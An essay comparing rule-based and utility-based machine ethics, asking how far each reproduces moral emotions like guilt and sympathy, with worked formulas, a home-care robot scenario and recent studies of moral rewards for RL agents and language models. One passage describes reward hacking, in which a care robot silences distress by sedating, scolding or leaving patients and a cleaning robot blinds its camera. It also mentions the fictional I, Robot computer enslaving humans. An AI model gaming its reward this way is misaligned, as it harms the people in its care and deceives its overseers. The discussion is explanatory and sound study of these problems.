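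1. *h* violated a norm that I accept,
2. I believe that I brought *h* about, and
3. I believe that I could have prevented *h*.

A program that uses the rule does more than produce a scripted apology. It can distinguish guilt from regret, which requires no norm, and from anger, which requires that somebody else was to blame. Its guilt disappears if it learns that nothing it could have done would have helped, and does not depend on whether anyone else knows. The rule therefore captures some of the causes of guilt that a functional match requires. Reproducing the effects of guilt takes further rules, such as "if guilty about *h*, apologise to the victim and try to repair *h*". Human guilt also varies in intensity, which some logicians, including Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, have represented with numbers.

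However, a person can believe all three things about himself and not feel bad. "I broke my word, I could have kept it, and I don't care" is an intelligible statement. The formula therefore defines having grounds for guilt rather than feeling guilty. A designer can narrow the gap by adding the effects of guilt, so that the program behaves as if it cared.

### The Andersons' case against robot emotion

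The Andersons think that an ethical robot is better off without emotions. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where each contributor responds separately, they point out that people who get carried away by their feelings often behave badly, and they would rather have a robot follow a sound principle. The Andersons think the robot must recognise the feelings of the people around it and respond to them properly, but need not have feelings itself. They also think it is wrong to fool the very young, the old or the disabled into believing that a robot feels something for them.

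Psychological evidence strengthens the case for rules, since people don't feel a learned aversion to some grave harms, and guilt can lead them to make excuses instead of amends. A robot with a duty to make amends would make them, and its designers can read its principle and correct it before anyone gets hurt, which nobody can do with a carer's temper.

Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who contributed to the same paper, agrees that ordinary care may need only rules that link facts about the patient to actions. But he doubts that a robot could make a patient feel cared for, in a sense close to love or friendship, without mimicking emotions and adjusting them to the situation. The Andersons could answer that robots shouldn't offer that kind of care. That seems reasonable, but lonely patients would still need someone else to provide it.

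A harder problem for rule-based systems is where their principles come from. MedEthEx learned its principles from ethicists' intuitions about cases, and emotion probably helped to shape those intuitions. A robot can apply the principles without any emotion, but when a new kind of case arises, its designers will have to consult people who have emotions again.

### McDowell on what rules leave out

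John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could write down everything that a good person knows. A kind person reliably sees what kindness requires. If she tried to reduce this to rules, however carefully, a case would eventually arise in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind about kindness, because no list of rules could have captured her understanding of it.

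McDowell argues that a person can judge consistently without following a rule, and he uses an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on as before. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Even in arithmetic, we depend on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell sees no reason to hold judgments about kindness to a stricter standard.

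A designer might try rules that allow for exceptions. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways to compute Kant's ethics. One uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion. A robot could then conclude that it must keep a promise, and withdraw that conclusion on learning that someone's life is at risk. This helps with exceptions the designer has thought of, but McDowell's worry is about exceptions the designer hasn't thought of.

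A designer could also give up on stated rules and train a system on examples. McDowell's argument is about what people can put into a formula, and it does not rule out a machine learning to see what a kind person sees. However, this does little to defend rule-based design. The best defence of rules seems to be the Andersons' own strategy of codifying only a narrow field in which experts mostly agree. That works as long as the cases stay narrow, but a patient's reasons for refusing a treatment may involve her religion, her marriage or anything else in her life.

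### What the machine still owes

When the religious patient refuses his antibiotic, MedEthEx advises the doctor to accept the refusal, even though accepting scored −2 on both avoiding harm and doing good. A doctor who rightly let the patient decide would still be sorry that he was dying, and might sit with him or ask again whether he wanted anything. MedEthEx does nothing after giving its advice, so it lacks this moral remainder.

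Ross wrote that when we rightly break a promise in order to help someone in distress, we feel compunction, though not shame, and have a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down. The Andersons' program implements his idea of competing duties but does nothing about the duty that is overridden.

This omission seems easy to fix. The machine still has the negative scores, and each one could create an obligation under the duty to make amends, which would last until the machine had explained itself, apologised or done something useful. A machine that kept track of these obligations would do much of what a conscientious person does after a hard choice.

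The system would still miss a case that Bernard Williams made famous in 1976. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He has violated no duty, so there is no negative score or debt, and the formula for guilt doesn't apply. But he will feel terrible in a way that a passer-by will not, and people would think less of him if he didn't. A programmer who has read Williams can add a rule about blameless harm, but she would be adding it because she understands how the driver feels.

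### Rigid words and flexible words

Even a correct principle contains words that the machine must interpret. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that this causes problems however designers handle it. If they fix the meanings rigidly, the machine will do things that most of us find wrong. For example, if they interpret Kant's ban on using people merely as means as "never start using physical force against anyone", a robot could not drag a man off an unsafe bridge. Arvan thinks adding exceptions doesn't help much, because people have never agreed on which exceptions to include.

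If designers leave the meanings flexible, the machine may find an interpretation that permits something horrific. Arvan's human example is a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he didn't kill the man, only didn't help him, and that the man had no right to his help. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not let humans come to harm decides to enslave them for their own protection. A third option is to let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour, but Arvan expects it to also learn our failings and perhaps magnify them, so he calls the problem a trilemma.

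Most people would be too horrified by the drowning to find the psychopath's excuse convincing. Emotion seems to limit which interpretations of a rule a decent person will take seriously, and a machine that has only the rule lacks that limit. Arvan himself puts more weight on imagination. He thinks people settle what moral words mean by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another, and that machines could learn to do this better than us.

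Arvan probably gives too much weight to disagreement. Philosophers dispute what "harm" means in the hardest cases, but everyone agrees that a broken hip is a harm. The Andersons suggest that machines should leave a decision to humans where the ethics is unsettled. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that declining to act is itself a choice with moral consequences, as it plainly is for a robot standing over an injured patient. Still, the robot can call an ambulance while it waits for a human to decide what else to do.

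### Tonkens on Kantian machines

In 2009, Ryan Tonkens raised a different kind of objection, about whether anyone who accepts Kant's ethics may build a Kantian machine. White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out the argument and tries to answer it. For Kant, a moral agent must be both rational and free, and according to Tonkens a free agent must be able to act wrongly. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically because its rules determine what it does, and such a robot is not free. If they built a free one, they would have made it to serve human purposes, and so treated it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. The robot would also deserve respect and rights that, Tonkens assumes, machine ethicists don't want to grant.

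White accepts that such a machine would deserve rights, and argues that we ought to grant them and even to build the machine. White also describes a less ambitious reply, Powers's later proposal of "limited behaviorism", which holds that a right act is equally right whether a person or a machine performs it. On this view, a machine that uses Kant's principle as a filter is only a tool, so we don't wrong it by using it.

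This reply succeeds, but it gives up any claim to equivalence. It also raises a question about the third condition in the formula for guilt, that I could have prevented the harm. A robot whose rules determine everything it does may have had a better action available, but it could not have chosen that action under those rules. If guilt requires the freedom that Tonkens describes, the robot can satisfy the formula without being guilty.

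### The promise and the fall, by the rules

Suppose the designer of the home-care robot uses all of these methods. The robot has a filter that forbids it to lie, or to reveal a confidence except to medical staff in an emergency. It also has the formula for guilt, a record of unmet duties, and MedEthEx's principle, though MedEthEx's designers didn't intend it for this use.

After her first fall, the patient asks the robot not to tell her daughter. The robot can agree or try to change her mind. Agreeing risks some harm, so it scores −1 on avoiding harm, while trying to change her mind scores +1. Neither action makes a difference to doing good. Trying to change her mind always scores −1 for autonomy. If the patient's fear of losing her home is reasonable, agreeing scores +2 for autonomy and the robot promises at once. If the fear is irrational, agreeing scores only +1 and the robot tries to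 change her mind. The choice depends on how reasonable her fear is, and the rules include no method for judging that. The robot also cannot promise only for that night, as the human carer might have done, because nobody put this on its list of actions.

The rule-based AI does well when the woman falls again. It calls an ambulance and, under the emergency exception, tells the crew about the first fall. Fear of blame doesn't keep it quiet, so it doesn't need guilt or pity to do its duty.

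The robot's next actions depend on how the designer wrote the norms. If the robot classes its promise as justified, it has violated no norm, so the formula produces no guilt and triggers no apology. The record of unmet duties corrects this, because keeping the promise scored −1 on avoiding harm and telling the crew broke a confidence. The robot therefore apologises to the patient and explains to the daughter why nobody told her, which is most of what the carer would do to repair things.

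But the carer would also be slower to make such a promise again, while the robot would not change unless someone intervened. A system like MedEthEx revises its principle when a new case contradicts it, but an ethicist must first tell it that the promise was a mistake, because it learns nothing from the patient's pain.

The robot's apology may not reassure the daughter much, because the robot apologises whenever it has an unmet duty on record and shows none of the carer's distress. It would be more useful for her to ask the technician whether anyone has changed the rule.

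## How much of moral emotion can a utility function reproduce?

A utility-based machine chooses the action with the highest expected score, so an emotion can affect its behaviour only by changing the score. Economists have faced the same problem in explaining why people share money and keep promises when selfishness would pay better. Some add terms for sympathy, envy, guilt or anger to a person's utility function, the formula that gives each outcome a score, and a designer can borrow these terms for a machine.

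### Sympathy as a weight

The simplest term gives another person's payoff a weight *w*:

score = own payoff + *w* × other person's payoff

Suppose that helping takes 3 points of welfare from an agent and gives 10 to the person in need. If the agent multiplies the other person's welfare by a weight *w*, helping changes the agent's score by 10*w* − 3, so the agent helps if *w* is above 0.3. *Homo economicus* has a *w* of 0, and a utilitarian machine sets *w* to 1 for everyone.

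*Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (2024) reports that simulated societies of utilitarians did far better than those of altruists or egoists. Utilitarian agents aim at something close to what the simulation measured, which makes the result less surprising.

A sympathy weight reproduces much of the motive in compassion. Arkin's governor mostly holds fire, whereas a machine with a positive *w* searches for ways to help, including ones that no rule lists. The machine need not share anyone's feelings. Railton argues that a system could infer other people's inner states from their behaviour and give their goals weight for their own sake, without "reliving the experience". But the bare formula counts a rich man's extra 10 the same as an equal gain in relief for a frightened patient. Compassion responds to suffering in particular, so a designer would have to give more weight to people who are badly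 off.

### Envy and guilt over apples

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they have less than others. For two people, their formula is

score = own payoff − *α* × (how far the other is ahead) − *β* × (how far I am ahead)

where a gap counts as zero if it runs the other way. With more people, the formula averages the gaps. Someone with 10 who faces someone with nothing scores 10 − 10*β* by keeping it all and 5 by sharing equally, so she prefers sharing if *β* is above one half.

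*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turns the formula into an intrinsic reward, a training signal for the agent's conduct that the designer defines separately from the task's payoff. The paper describes the *α* term as a simplified model of envy and the *β* term as a simplified model of guilt. Groups of five agents learned to play two video games, earning 1 point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and never if the agents strip an area bare.

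Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned the water in Cleanup, and the group collected many more apples. Envy made no difference there, but in Harvest one envious agent was enough to prevent overpicking by fining greedy agents. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, and the group lost many points this way.

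An agent that overpicks gains at once, but the shortage comes much later, and learning agents are poor at connecting the two. Guilt and envy supply an immediate penalty. Delaying that penalty removed the benefit. Human guilt may be useful for a similar reason, since it makes a wrong unpleasant long before its consequences arrive.

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt worked only when most of the group had it. The *β* term also has different triggers from guilt. It penalises an agent for being ahead after finding a good tree by luck, although the agent has harmed nobody, and it doesn't penalise an agent for hurting a richer neighbour.

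### Living up to expectations

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, connect guilt to letting somebody down. In the simple version, if B has to decide how much money to return to A,

B's score = B's payoff − *θ* × (what A expected − what A got)

where *θ* is B's sensitivity to guilt and the bracket counts as zero if A got at least what she expected.

Suppose B holds 10 and A expects 5 back. If B keeps everything, A is 5 short and B's utility is 10 − 5*θ*. If B returns half, B feels no guilt and has a utility of 5. B therefore returns half only if *θ* is above 1. Returning 2 or 3 is never the best choice unless *θ* is exactly 1, because each unit returned takes 1 from B and reduces the guilt term by *θ*. If A expects nothing, B feels no guilt and keeps the 10, however large *θ* is.

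The formula explains why promises often work. If B promises to return half and A believes it, A's expectation rises, and so does the guilt B would feel about keeping the money. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) adds that guilt can determine what people do without anyone feeling it. A guilt-averse B, for example, returns the 5 and so has nothing to feel guilty about. B can only guess what A expected, so the economists don't claim that the score measures an experience. It matches behaviour by predicting the choices of someone who wants to avoid guilt.

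They also define a second kind of guilt, which depends on blame. Ann and Bob can each steal 2 dollars from Cleo, who will see that her money is gone but not who took it. If Ann steals alone and feels guilty about the loss itself, her score is 2 − 2*θ*. With a *θ* of 1.5, that is −1, so she doesn't steal. If she minds only Cleo's blame, and Cleo thinks it equally likely that Bob did it, her score is 2 − *θ*. With the same *θ*, that is 0.5, so she steals. A designer who wants a robot to behave well when nobody is watching needs to give it guilt about the loss itself.

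Both versions depend on what people expect, which is not always what they are owed. The 2020 survey gives the example of a taxi driver who expects a passenger's whole wallet as a tip; the passenger might enjoy giving him nothing. I would worry more about the opposite case, where a neglected patient has learned to expect nothing and so would cause a guilt-averse robot no guilt. The robot could even reduce its guilt by persuading her to expect less. A designer could replace what people expect with what they are entitled to expect, but somebody would then have to write rules specifying those entitlements.

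### Gratitude and anger

Gratitude and anger depend on what other people meant to do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg review models of reciprocity, which they class as a motive and not an emotion, in which

B's score = B's payoff + *θ* × (A's kindness to B) × (B's kindness to A)

A person's kindness is what she believes she is giving, minus the average of the most and the least she could have given. Suppose A could have given B anything from 0 to 10, and gives 8 without expecting any return. Her kindness is 8 − 5 = 3. B can now give back 4 (kindness 2) or nothing (kindness −2). Giving back 4 scores 6*θ* − 4 and giving nothing scores −6*θ*, so B repays her if *θ* is above one third. If A had given only 2, her kindness would be −3, and B would prefer to give nothing, whatever the value of *θ*.

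If A gave the 8 because she was sure of getting 4 back, her gift would count as less kind, and B would have less reason to repay it. Under guilt aversion, however, her confidence gives B more reason to repay. A designer therefore has to decide which emotion the machine should copy.

A utility function for anger must also specify whom to blame. In a model that Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith published in 2019, a person is frustrated when the best she can still get falls short of what she expected. She may then lash out at anyone, at people whose actions contributed to the shortfall, or only at people who meant to thwart her. People do all three, but a designer would presumably want a machine to do only the last.

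### Two machines that calculate

Before MedEthEx, the Andersons built a utilitarian program called Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, gives the sum they used:

total net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose a son is thinking of driving his mother to the seaside. She has a 50% chance of three hours of great pleasure (intensity 2), which contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. He has an 80% chance of two hours of mild boredom (intensity −1), which contributes −1 × 2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The trip therefore scores 1.4, compared with 0 for staying at home. The user supplies these estimates, so the program, like MedEthEx, relies on a person to notice what is morally relevant. The Andersons switched to a duty-based approach partly because adding up pleasure and displeasure in this way could justify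 killing one person to save five.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a robot that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions itself. The experiments used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. About once a second, the other robot guessed where the "human" was heading from its gaze. It then listed up to five places it could go, including points on the human's path, and simulated what would happen to both of them in each case. If the human would stay safe, each option's score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying orders. If the human would end up too close to a danger, only the human's safety counted.

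The robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself but walked there when the human ordered it to. When the human headed for danger, the robot blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human got. It also blocked the human when it had orders to go elsewhere, then carried out those orders.

The robot's behaviour looks like self-sacrifice, but its model of a human assumed only that people walk in straight lines, are less safe near danger, stop when a robot is within half a metre, and like robots to obey them. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a richer model could predict emotions too. The scoring also ranks human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, so it isn't a plain sum of welfare. An earlier version, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield,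 2015), came closer to such a sum because the robot would risk colliding with a person to prevent the greater harm of a fall into a hole.

Close scores can paralyse a machine of this kind. Robohub reports a test in which an earlier robot of Winfield's faced two other robots in danger at once. In one run, it dithered between them and rescued neither. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield placed his robot among Moor's explicit ethical agents but called it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose its values or justify what it did.

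### Emotion as a learning signal

The formulas so far add an emotion to what the agent wants. Another line of research looks for emotion in how the agent learns. A reinforcement learner constantly compares what happens with what it predicted:

prediction error = reward received + value of new situation − value of old situation

In 2015, Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker proposed that an agent's joy is a positive prediction error, which occurs when it gets more than it predicted, and that distress is a negative one. Hope and fear, in their account, reflect how good or bad the agent's present situation looks. This explains why joy fades when a reward becomes routine, since the agent comes to predict it. Some human evidence supports the idea. Rutledge and colleagues found in 2014 that people's happiness during a gambling task depended less on how much they had won than on whether they were doing better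 than expected.

None of these is yet a moral emotion, because the reward may be entirely selfish. A designer could include other people's welfare in the reward and have the robot compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. If a patient's welfare ends up at −10 and would have been −2 had the robot warned someone, the signal is 8, but it is 0 if her welfare would have been −10 anyway. This is closer to a functional match than a formula that only deters, because the robot's own part in the harm causes the signal, and the signal changes what the robot does next time. The signal would be above zero even in the case of Williams's lorry driver, who broke no rule but would have spared the child by taking another road.

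### Guilt at a price

In the guilt formula, enough money outweighs any guilt. If B's *θ* is 2, B scores 0 by keeping A's money and 5 by returning half. But if a third person offers B 6 to keep the money, keeping it scores 6, so B keeps it. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. A likely explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for the time.

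People weigh guilt against other considerations, and sometimes they should. Most of us would break a lunch date to take a stranger to hospital. A designer can also specify that no benefit outweighs certain harms, as Vanderelst and Winfield did with human safety, though this amounts to adding a rule.

The formula's treatment of guilt after the harm is harder to fix. If B can still repay A, the formula works well, because repaying reduces the shortfall and B's guilt with it. But if A has died, guilt lowers the value of all B's remaining options by the same amount, so it has no effect on which one B chooses. In people, guilt about harm they can't undo is often the most powerful kind, and it may lead them to confess or to look after the dead person's family. A utility-based machine would do these things only if they improved its score for some other reason.

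### One thought too many

A care robot that maximises total welfare gives its own patient no priority. It would leave her halfway through lunch to help two strangers who needed it slightly more. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, counts impartiality among the reasons why consequentialism suits machines. Impartiality may well be a virtue in a hospital administrator, but a carer has specific obligations to particular people. The obvious fix is to give the robot's own patient a larger weight, *w*.

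Bernard Williams thought that this sort of repair misses something. He imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might justify saving her by showing that morality permits husbands to favour their wives. Williams replied that a husband who needs that justification has "one thought too many". His wife would hope that "it's my wife" was enough to motivate him. A machine that multiplies her welfare by a larger *w* to decide whom to save has the same problem, as does one that checks a list of duties.

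Railton answered this kind of objection in 1984. He described a husband, Juan, who does things for his wife because he loves her, without asking whether each kindness is best for the world. Juan is still a consequentialist, because he would try to change how he lives if he came to think that it did more harm than good. Consequentialism is a standard for what makes an act right, and constant calculation may be a poor way to meet it. A designer could likewise use outcomes to train the robot's habits and then let it act on them without calculating. Cushman's model-free learner already works this way. I think Railton's reply answers the charge that a consequentialist must always be calculating, but Juan's wife may still mind that his devotion depends on its consequences.

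Outcome scores also leave out what an act reveals about the person who does it. Railton asked his students about saving five people from a trolley by beckoning to a man, who would then step in front of it. Most said that one should not beckon. But most approved of waving the five off the track, even though a sixth person would see the wave and step into the trolley's path. One person dies and five live in both cases, so a score that counts only lives treats them alike. The students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving, and they expected to feel shame after beckoning and guilt after waving. Railton stresses that these classroom polls are only suggestive.

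Railton concludes that we should let machines learn what matters, as children do. Toddlers will help a stranger finish a failed task without a reward, and three-year-olds resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. A machine could start with curiosity and trust, withdraw that trust from people who abuse it, and learn the rest by watching and working with people. This approach is more promising than writing a formula for every emotion, although Railton says he has no expertise in how to build it.

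### Stopping the tears

A robot that learns from people's distress can usually observe only signs of it, such as crying or a raised voice. If its reward goes up when the crying stops, it may learn to comfort people, but it may also learn to sedate them, distract them or scold them until they cry in private. If the reward depends only on the crying it hears, the robot can also increase it by leaving the room, which Haidt would not call compassion. AI researchers call this general problem reward hacking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its camera.

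Designers can make cheating harder by combining several signs of distress, asking the patient later how she is, or rewarding the robot for removing the cause of her distress. The last method works only if the robot understands her well enough to identify the cause. People sometimes cheat too, for example when they tell a child to stop crying, but most parents would be upset to find that they had only taught the child to hide the distress.

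### The promise and the fall, by the numbers

Suppose the home-care robot simulates outcomes, gives its patient a large weight, and has both the guilt-aversion term and the learning signal. After her first fall, she asks it not to tell her daughter. Leaving guilt aside for a moment, the robot might make these estimates:

| | Relief or distress now | Serious fall (−60) | Losing her home (−40) | Expected score |
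|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | +5 | 20% chance | 0% | −7 |
| Tell the daughter | −5 | 5% chance | 30% chance | −20 |

The robot keeps the secret, and would reveal it only if it put the chance of a serious fall without a warning above about 42%. It weighs the possible outcomes, always reaches a decision, and needs no further motive to act on it. But the decision depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the table. A human carer sees how frightened the woman is of losing her home, whereas the robot needs a model of her good enough to produce the −40.

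Without the guilt term, the robot might make her feel better by promising to keep quiet, then call her daughter anyway. The term discourages this because the promise leads her to expect silence. But her daughter also expects to hear about falls, so the robot incurs some guilt whatever it does.

The utility-based robot is better than the rule-based one at preventing the second fall. Moving the loose rug and listening at night take little effort and reduce the risk, so the robot does both without being told to. When she falls again, it calls an ambulance and tells the crew about the first fall, because her health now outweighs keeping the secret. It stays and talks to her if it predicts that this will calm her.

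The robot also learns from the fall, without anyone telling it to reconsider. It expected −7 from keeping the secret and got 5 − 60 = −55, an error of −48. If it adjusts its estimate by a tenth of the error, the value of keeping such a secret falls to −11.8. That is still better than −20, so the robot would make the promise again, though the margin is smaller. This seems about right after one piece of bad luck.

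A utility function reproduces repair less reliably. It is too late to give the daughter the warning she expected, so her disappointment lowers the utility of every option equally. The robot apologises only if it predicts that an apology will do some good. An apology probably will, and the robot may word it well because it can simulate her reaction to several versions. But if she learns that it picked the version most likely to calm her down, she has little reason to take the apology as a sign of regret.

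## What happens when rule-based and utility-based agents are tested side by side?

A comparison of two imaginary care robots depends heavily on the numbers invented for them. A few research groups have instead trained software agents, some to follow a rule and some to maximize a total score, and recorded how the agents behaved.

### Simple learners in three games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started with simple agents that each learned a value for every move in every situation, much like Cushman's model-free learner. The agents played in pairs for 10,000 rounds, simultaneously choosing whether to cooperate or defect in each round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

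The moral agents learned from an intrinsic reward instead of their own payoff:

utilitarian reward = own payoff + other player's payoff

deontological reward = −*ξ* if the agent defects on a player who cooperated in the last round, and 0 otherwise

where *ξ* is the size of the penalty, which was 5 in this study.

The rule-based (deontological) and utility-based (utilitarian) agents behaved the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they always ended up cooperating with each other, and a selfish agent exploited both kinds in all 100 runs. The other two games give a selfish agent less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, it exploited the moral agents in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator, it did so in at most 43%. The deontological agents also produced total payoffs as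 high as the utilitarian agents, although their reward didn't take totals into account.

An agent rewarded for equal payoffs was harder to exploit. It defected against the selfish agent in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, much as an envious person might. It also exploited cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, since the agent cooperated after longer training.

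The deontological agent's continued cooperation with the selfish one is odd, because once the other player has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn it a reward of 0. The cooperation must come from some other feature of the program, perhaps how it breaks ties.

### Working through the payoffs

For Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the same team used slightly different payoffs. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell:

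| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other player does. A utilitarian agent adds both players' points together. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 4. Against a defector, cooperating gives 4 and defecting gives 2. Cooperating is therefore always 2 points better in a single round, which leaves the agent open to exploitation. Over ten rounds with a player who always defects, the utilitarian agent earns no points itself and the other player earns 40. If both defected, they would earn 10 each. Being exploited still gives the utilitarian agent a higher reward, because the combined total is 40 instead of 20.

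The deontological agent loses 3 points if it defects against a player who cooperated last time. If the other player defected last time, the agent scores 0 whatever it does.

Tennant and colleagues don't describe either reward as an emotion, so these comparisons are an interpretation of how the rewards are calculated. The utilitarian reward resembles sympathy without resentment, because the agent values the other player's points as much as its own, however badly that player treats it. The deontological reward resembles guilt without forgiveness or anger. The agent is penalized for betraying a cooperator, but after the other player betrays it, it has no reason to retaliate or to make peace.

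Even the guilt is incomplete. Suppose the agent betrays a cooperator, who retaliates in the next round. The agent may then defect again without a penalty because the other player's last move was a defection, whereas a guilty person would recognise that she had started it.

### A small language model learns to cooperate

In the 2025 study, Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given). In each prompt, they gave the model the payoff table and the moves from the last round, and asked which move would earn it the highest score. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" to keep the model from simply reproducing text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its earlier training.

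The model trained for 1,000 episodes of five games each against an opponent that copied its last move. The researchers repeated each kind of training five times. With its own payoff as the reward, the model learned to defect. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate, although the researchers still prompted it to get the highest score for itself. With the deontological reward, it avoided betraying a cooperator nearly 100% of the time and came to cooperate in general.

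Another version received its own payoff minus the deontological penalty. It cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs, but it too learned not to betray cooperators, because betrayal gains 1 point and incurs a 3-point penalty, as the table shows. In a game where betrayal gained more than 3 points, the same reward would favour betrayal. A large enough gain can outweigh the guilt term in the economists' formula in the same way.

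The researchers also spent 500 episodes training some models to be selfish, then switched them to a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned the selfish strategy during training, and when tested they played much like models trained only with a moral reward.

The deontological and utilitarian models behaved differently when tested on four new games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, but mostly defected after a defection. An observer might take this for resentment, though nothing in the reward encouraged it. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even where defecting would have produced a higher combined score. In one new game, two defectors get 4 points each, two cooperators get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. Against a random opponent,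 defecting produces an expected total of 4 and cooperating produces 1. The model still cooperated, so it had apparently learned a rule to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models kept choosing the names they had learned, which made the selfish model look moral and the morally trained ones look worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect. The researchers also tested a plain-language version, in which the model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean it alone. Choices there were closer to random, though the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation. Training with the penalty or the sum clearly changed how the models played, but that change is weak evidence that they acquired a moral principle.

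### Three theories, 680 dilemmas

We can learn little from a two-move game about how an agent would reason through a real dilemma. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained models on dilemmas described in words. They used 680 cases on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. A larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every case as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what an action shows about one's character. An and Du treated its choice under each theory as that theory's correct answer. In one case, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

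The theories led to different answers in only 171 of the 680 cases, although An and Du had deliberately chosen contentious ones. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each theory, using 119 of these 171 cases for training and another 50 for testing. Each copy gained 3 points for its theory's answer, lost 1 for the other answer and lost 3 for an unclear one. It could gain up to 2 more for using words from a list associated with its theory.

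An and Du measured how far each copy's choices on the test cases matched each theory, and scaled the three scores so that they add up to 1:

| Theory taught | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The deontological copy reached its best score halfway through training and then got worse. The virtue copy never improved on its starting point, which An and Du attribute to the base model's existing preference for virtue answers.

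Utilitarianism may be easier to teach because it has one standard for every case, whereas deontology has many kinds of duty. Fifty test cases are too few to be sure of that. The copies also learned Claude's idea of deontology, which a Kantian might not accept, and they earned extra points for sounding like deontologists whether or not duties had influenced their choice.

An and Du define each theory by the set of actions it approves, which they call a consequentialist view. This definition suits a training signal, but it leaves out much of what deontologists care about. For example, John's bungled lie to Sally would be fully approved, even though he meant to deceive her.

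### Arguing with a deontological chatbot

The choice of theory also affects the people who talk to these machines. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged them all again on their own.

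A harmful act did more good than harm in only half of the dilemmas. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate their deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. The average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, and was still 0.37 two weeks later. The average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, then fell to 0.44. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. They may be right, but everyone saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their answers.

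In the second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 policies that neither chatbot had discussed. The analysis estimated how much each chatbot affected these ratings through people's moral inclinations. The deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, including abortion rights, firearm restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

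It is hard to think of a duty that forbids all 11. Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological reasoning makes people wary of doing wrong, and that rejecting a new policy feels safer than endorsing it. Their measure, unlike the CNI model, also can't separate respect for a norm from a preference for doing nothing. The chatbot may therefore have taught people partly to respect duties and partly to prefer inaction.

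People didn't ignore moral arguments from a machine that they took to have no feelings, though Lyu and colleagues had thought they might. A machine's arguments can evidently influence someone's moral judgement, as a carer's visible distress can.

### Kant as a payoff

Several of these experiments turned both theories into rewards, which is a utility-based method. They may therefore have compared two ways of assigning points rather than two theories.

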